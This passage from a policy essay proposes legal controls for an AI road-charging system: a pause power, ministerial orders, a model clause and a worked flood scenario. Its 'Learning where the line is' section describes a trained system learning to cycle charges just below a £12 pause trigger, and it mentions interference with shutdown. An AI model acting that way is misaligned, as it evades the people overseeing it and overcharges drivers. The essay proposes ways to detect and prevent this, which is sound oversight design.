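The law can help in a limited way. The Kill Switch Act treats interference with a shutdown as an incident even if nobody has been hurt. The same rule should apply to AI policy systems, because a system that has evaded one instruction may later evade a more important one.

### Learning where the line is

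A system could also obey every instruction and still escape control by staying just short of the conditions that trigger a pause. Suppose the law requires a pause whenever a charge stays above £12 for a full hour, and the operator trains the system on a score that falls with every pause. The system might learn to charge £14 for 45 minutes, drop to £11.90 for 15 minutes, then repeat the cycle. Drivers would pay about £13.50 on average without ever triggering a pause. This could happen without anyone programming it or the system wishing to deceive, because training would favour the pattern that scored best.

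An AI system that learns what triggers an override resembles a central bank that anticipates one. The effect is worse in one respect, because the system moves only towards whatever the trigger measures, while the bank in Lohmann's model moves towards the policy that ministers want.

Statistics can reveal whether charges are being kept just below a £12 trigger. If the system would normally set about 200 charges a day between £11 and £12 and 150 between £12 and £13, but the records show 330 and 20, something is pushing charges below £12. Random checks also help, because the system cannot learn which decisions the panel will examine. If the trigger also covers reasonable suspicion of a breach, the system has no exact threshold to learn.

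The operator could also leave pauses and orders out of the scores used for training. Training would then reward the system less for avoiding them, but the system would also learn nothing from the corrections. It seems better to accept that loss and let engineers study each override and decide what to change.

### A model clause

A clause for the road-charging system could read as follows.

1. **Limits.** The System sets charges within the limits, and for the goal, in the published remit. The Operator must ensure that the System cannot change the remit or the means of stopping it.
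2. **Pause.** The duty controller may pause the System in any zone on reasonable suspicion that it is using false data, breaching the remit or resisting an instruction. The published timetable of charges then applies.
3. **Orders.** The Minister may by order set a charge or change the goal for up to 14 days, if Parliament has approved the order. If safety is in immediate danger, the Minister may act first, but the order lapses after three days unless Parliament approves it. Days count whether or not Parliament is sitting.
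4. **Proof.** Two named officials must confirm each order directly with the Minister before it takes effect.
5. **Publication.** The Operator must publish each pause within an hour. The Minister must publish each order, with reasons and the Review Panel's opinion, before it takes effect. In an emergency the opinion may follow within 24 hours.
6. **Return.** When an order ends, the timetable applies. Only the Panel may return control to the System, after any tests it thinks necessary. If it has not decided within 21 days of a pause or the end of an order, Parliament must decide.
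7. **Readiness.** The Operator must staff the controller's post at all hours and use the timetable on one day in each quarter, which the Panel chooses at short notice.
8. **Training.** The Operator must not use pauses or orders to score the System in training.

Suppose the river floods four zones at 6 pm on a Friday. The cameras there count no cars, so the system treats the roads as empty and cuts their charges to zero, which encourages drivers to go that way. It raises the charge to the £15 maximum in a fifth zone, which has the only open bridge.

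At 6.20 the police tell the controller that the four zones are under water. The system's display shows quiet roads, but the controller acts on the police report and pauses all five zones at 6.25. The timetable charge of £4 then applies, but it doesn't keep anyone out of the water, so the police still have to close the roads.

The Minister wants the bridge to be free so that people can leave, and signs an emergency order at 6.50. Two officials ring back on a number they already hold. The order and its reasons appear at 7.05, and the charge falls to zero. The Panel publishes its opinion on Saturday, agreeing with the order but advising the Minister to end it when the water goes down.

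By Monday the roads are dry. Local elections are five weeks away and the free bridge is popular, so the Minister asks Parliament to extend the order. Parliament refuses, so the order lapses that evening and the £4 charge returns.

The Panel has meanwhile replayed Friday's data and found that the system cannot tell a broken camera from an empty road. The previous version has the same fault. Pausing five zones was reasonable on Friday night, but a camera could fail anywhere, so the controller now pauses the other 95. The supplier needs 16 days to repair the system, and the Panel returns control to it 18 days after the wider pause. By then the timetable has replaced about 180,000 of the system's decisions. Traffic has been slower, but staff knew how to run the timetable because they had used it on a trial day in the previous quarter.

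The 21-day limit creates separate deadlines for zones paused on different days, even when they share a fault. The controller paused the five zones on Friday, three days before the other 95, so their deadline falls on the day the Panel finishes. If the repair had taken slightly longer, the five would have gone to Parliament three days before the rest. The clause should set one deadline for all zones with a common fault, counted from the day the Panel identifies it.

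The clause also provides no refund for the drivers who paid £15 to cross the bridge before 6.25. Robodebt's victims often had to fight their debts one at a time. A ninth subsection could require the Operator to refund the difference automatically whenever the Panel finds that a fault raised a charge.
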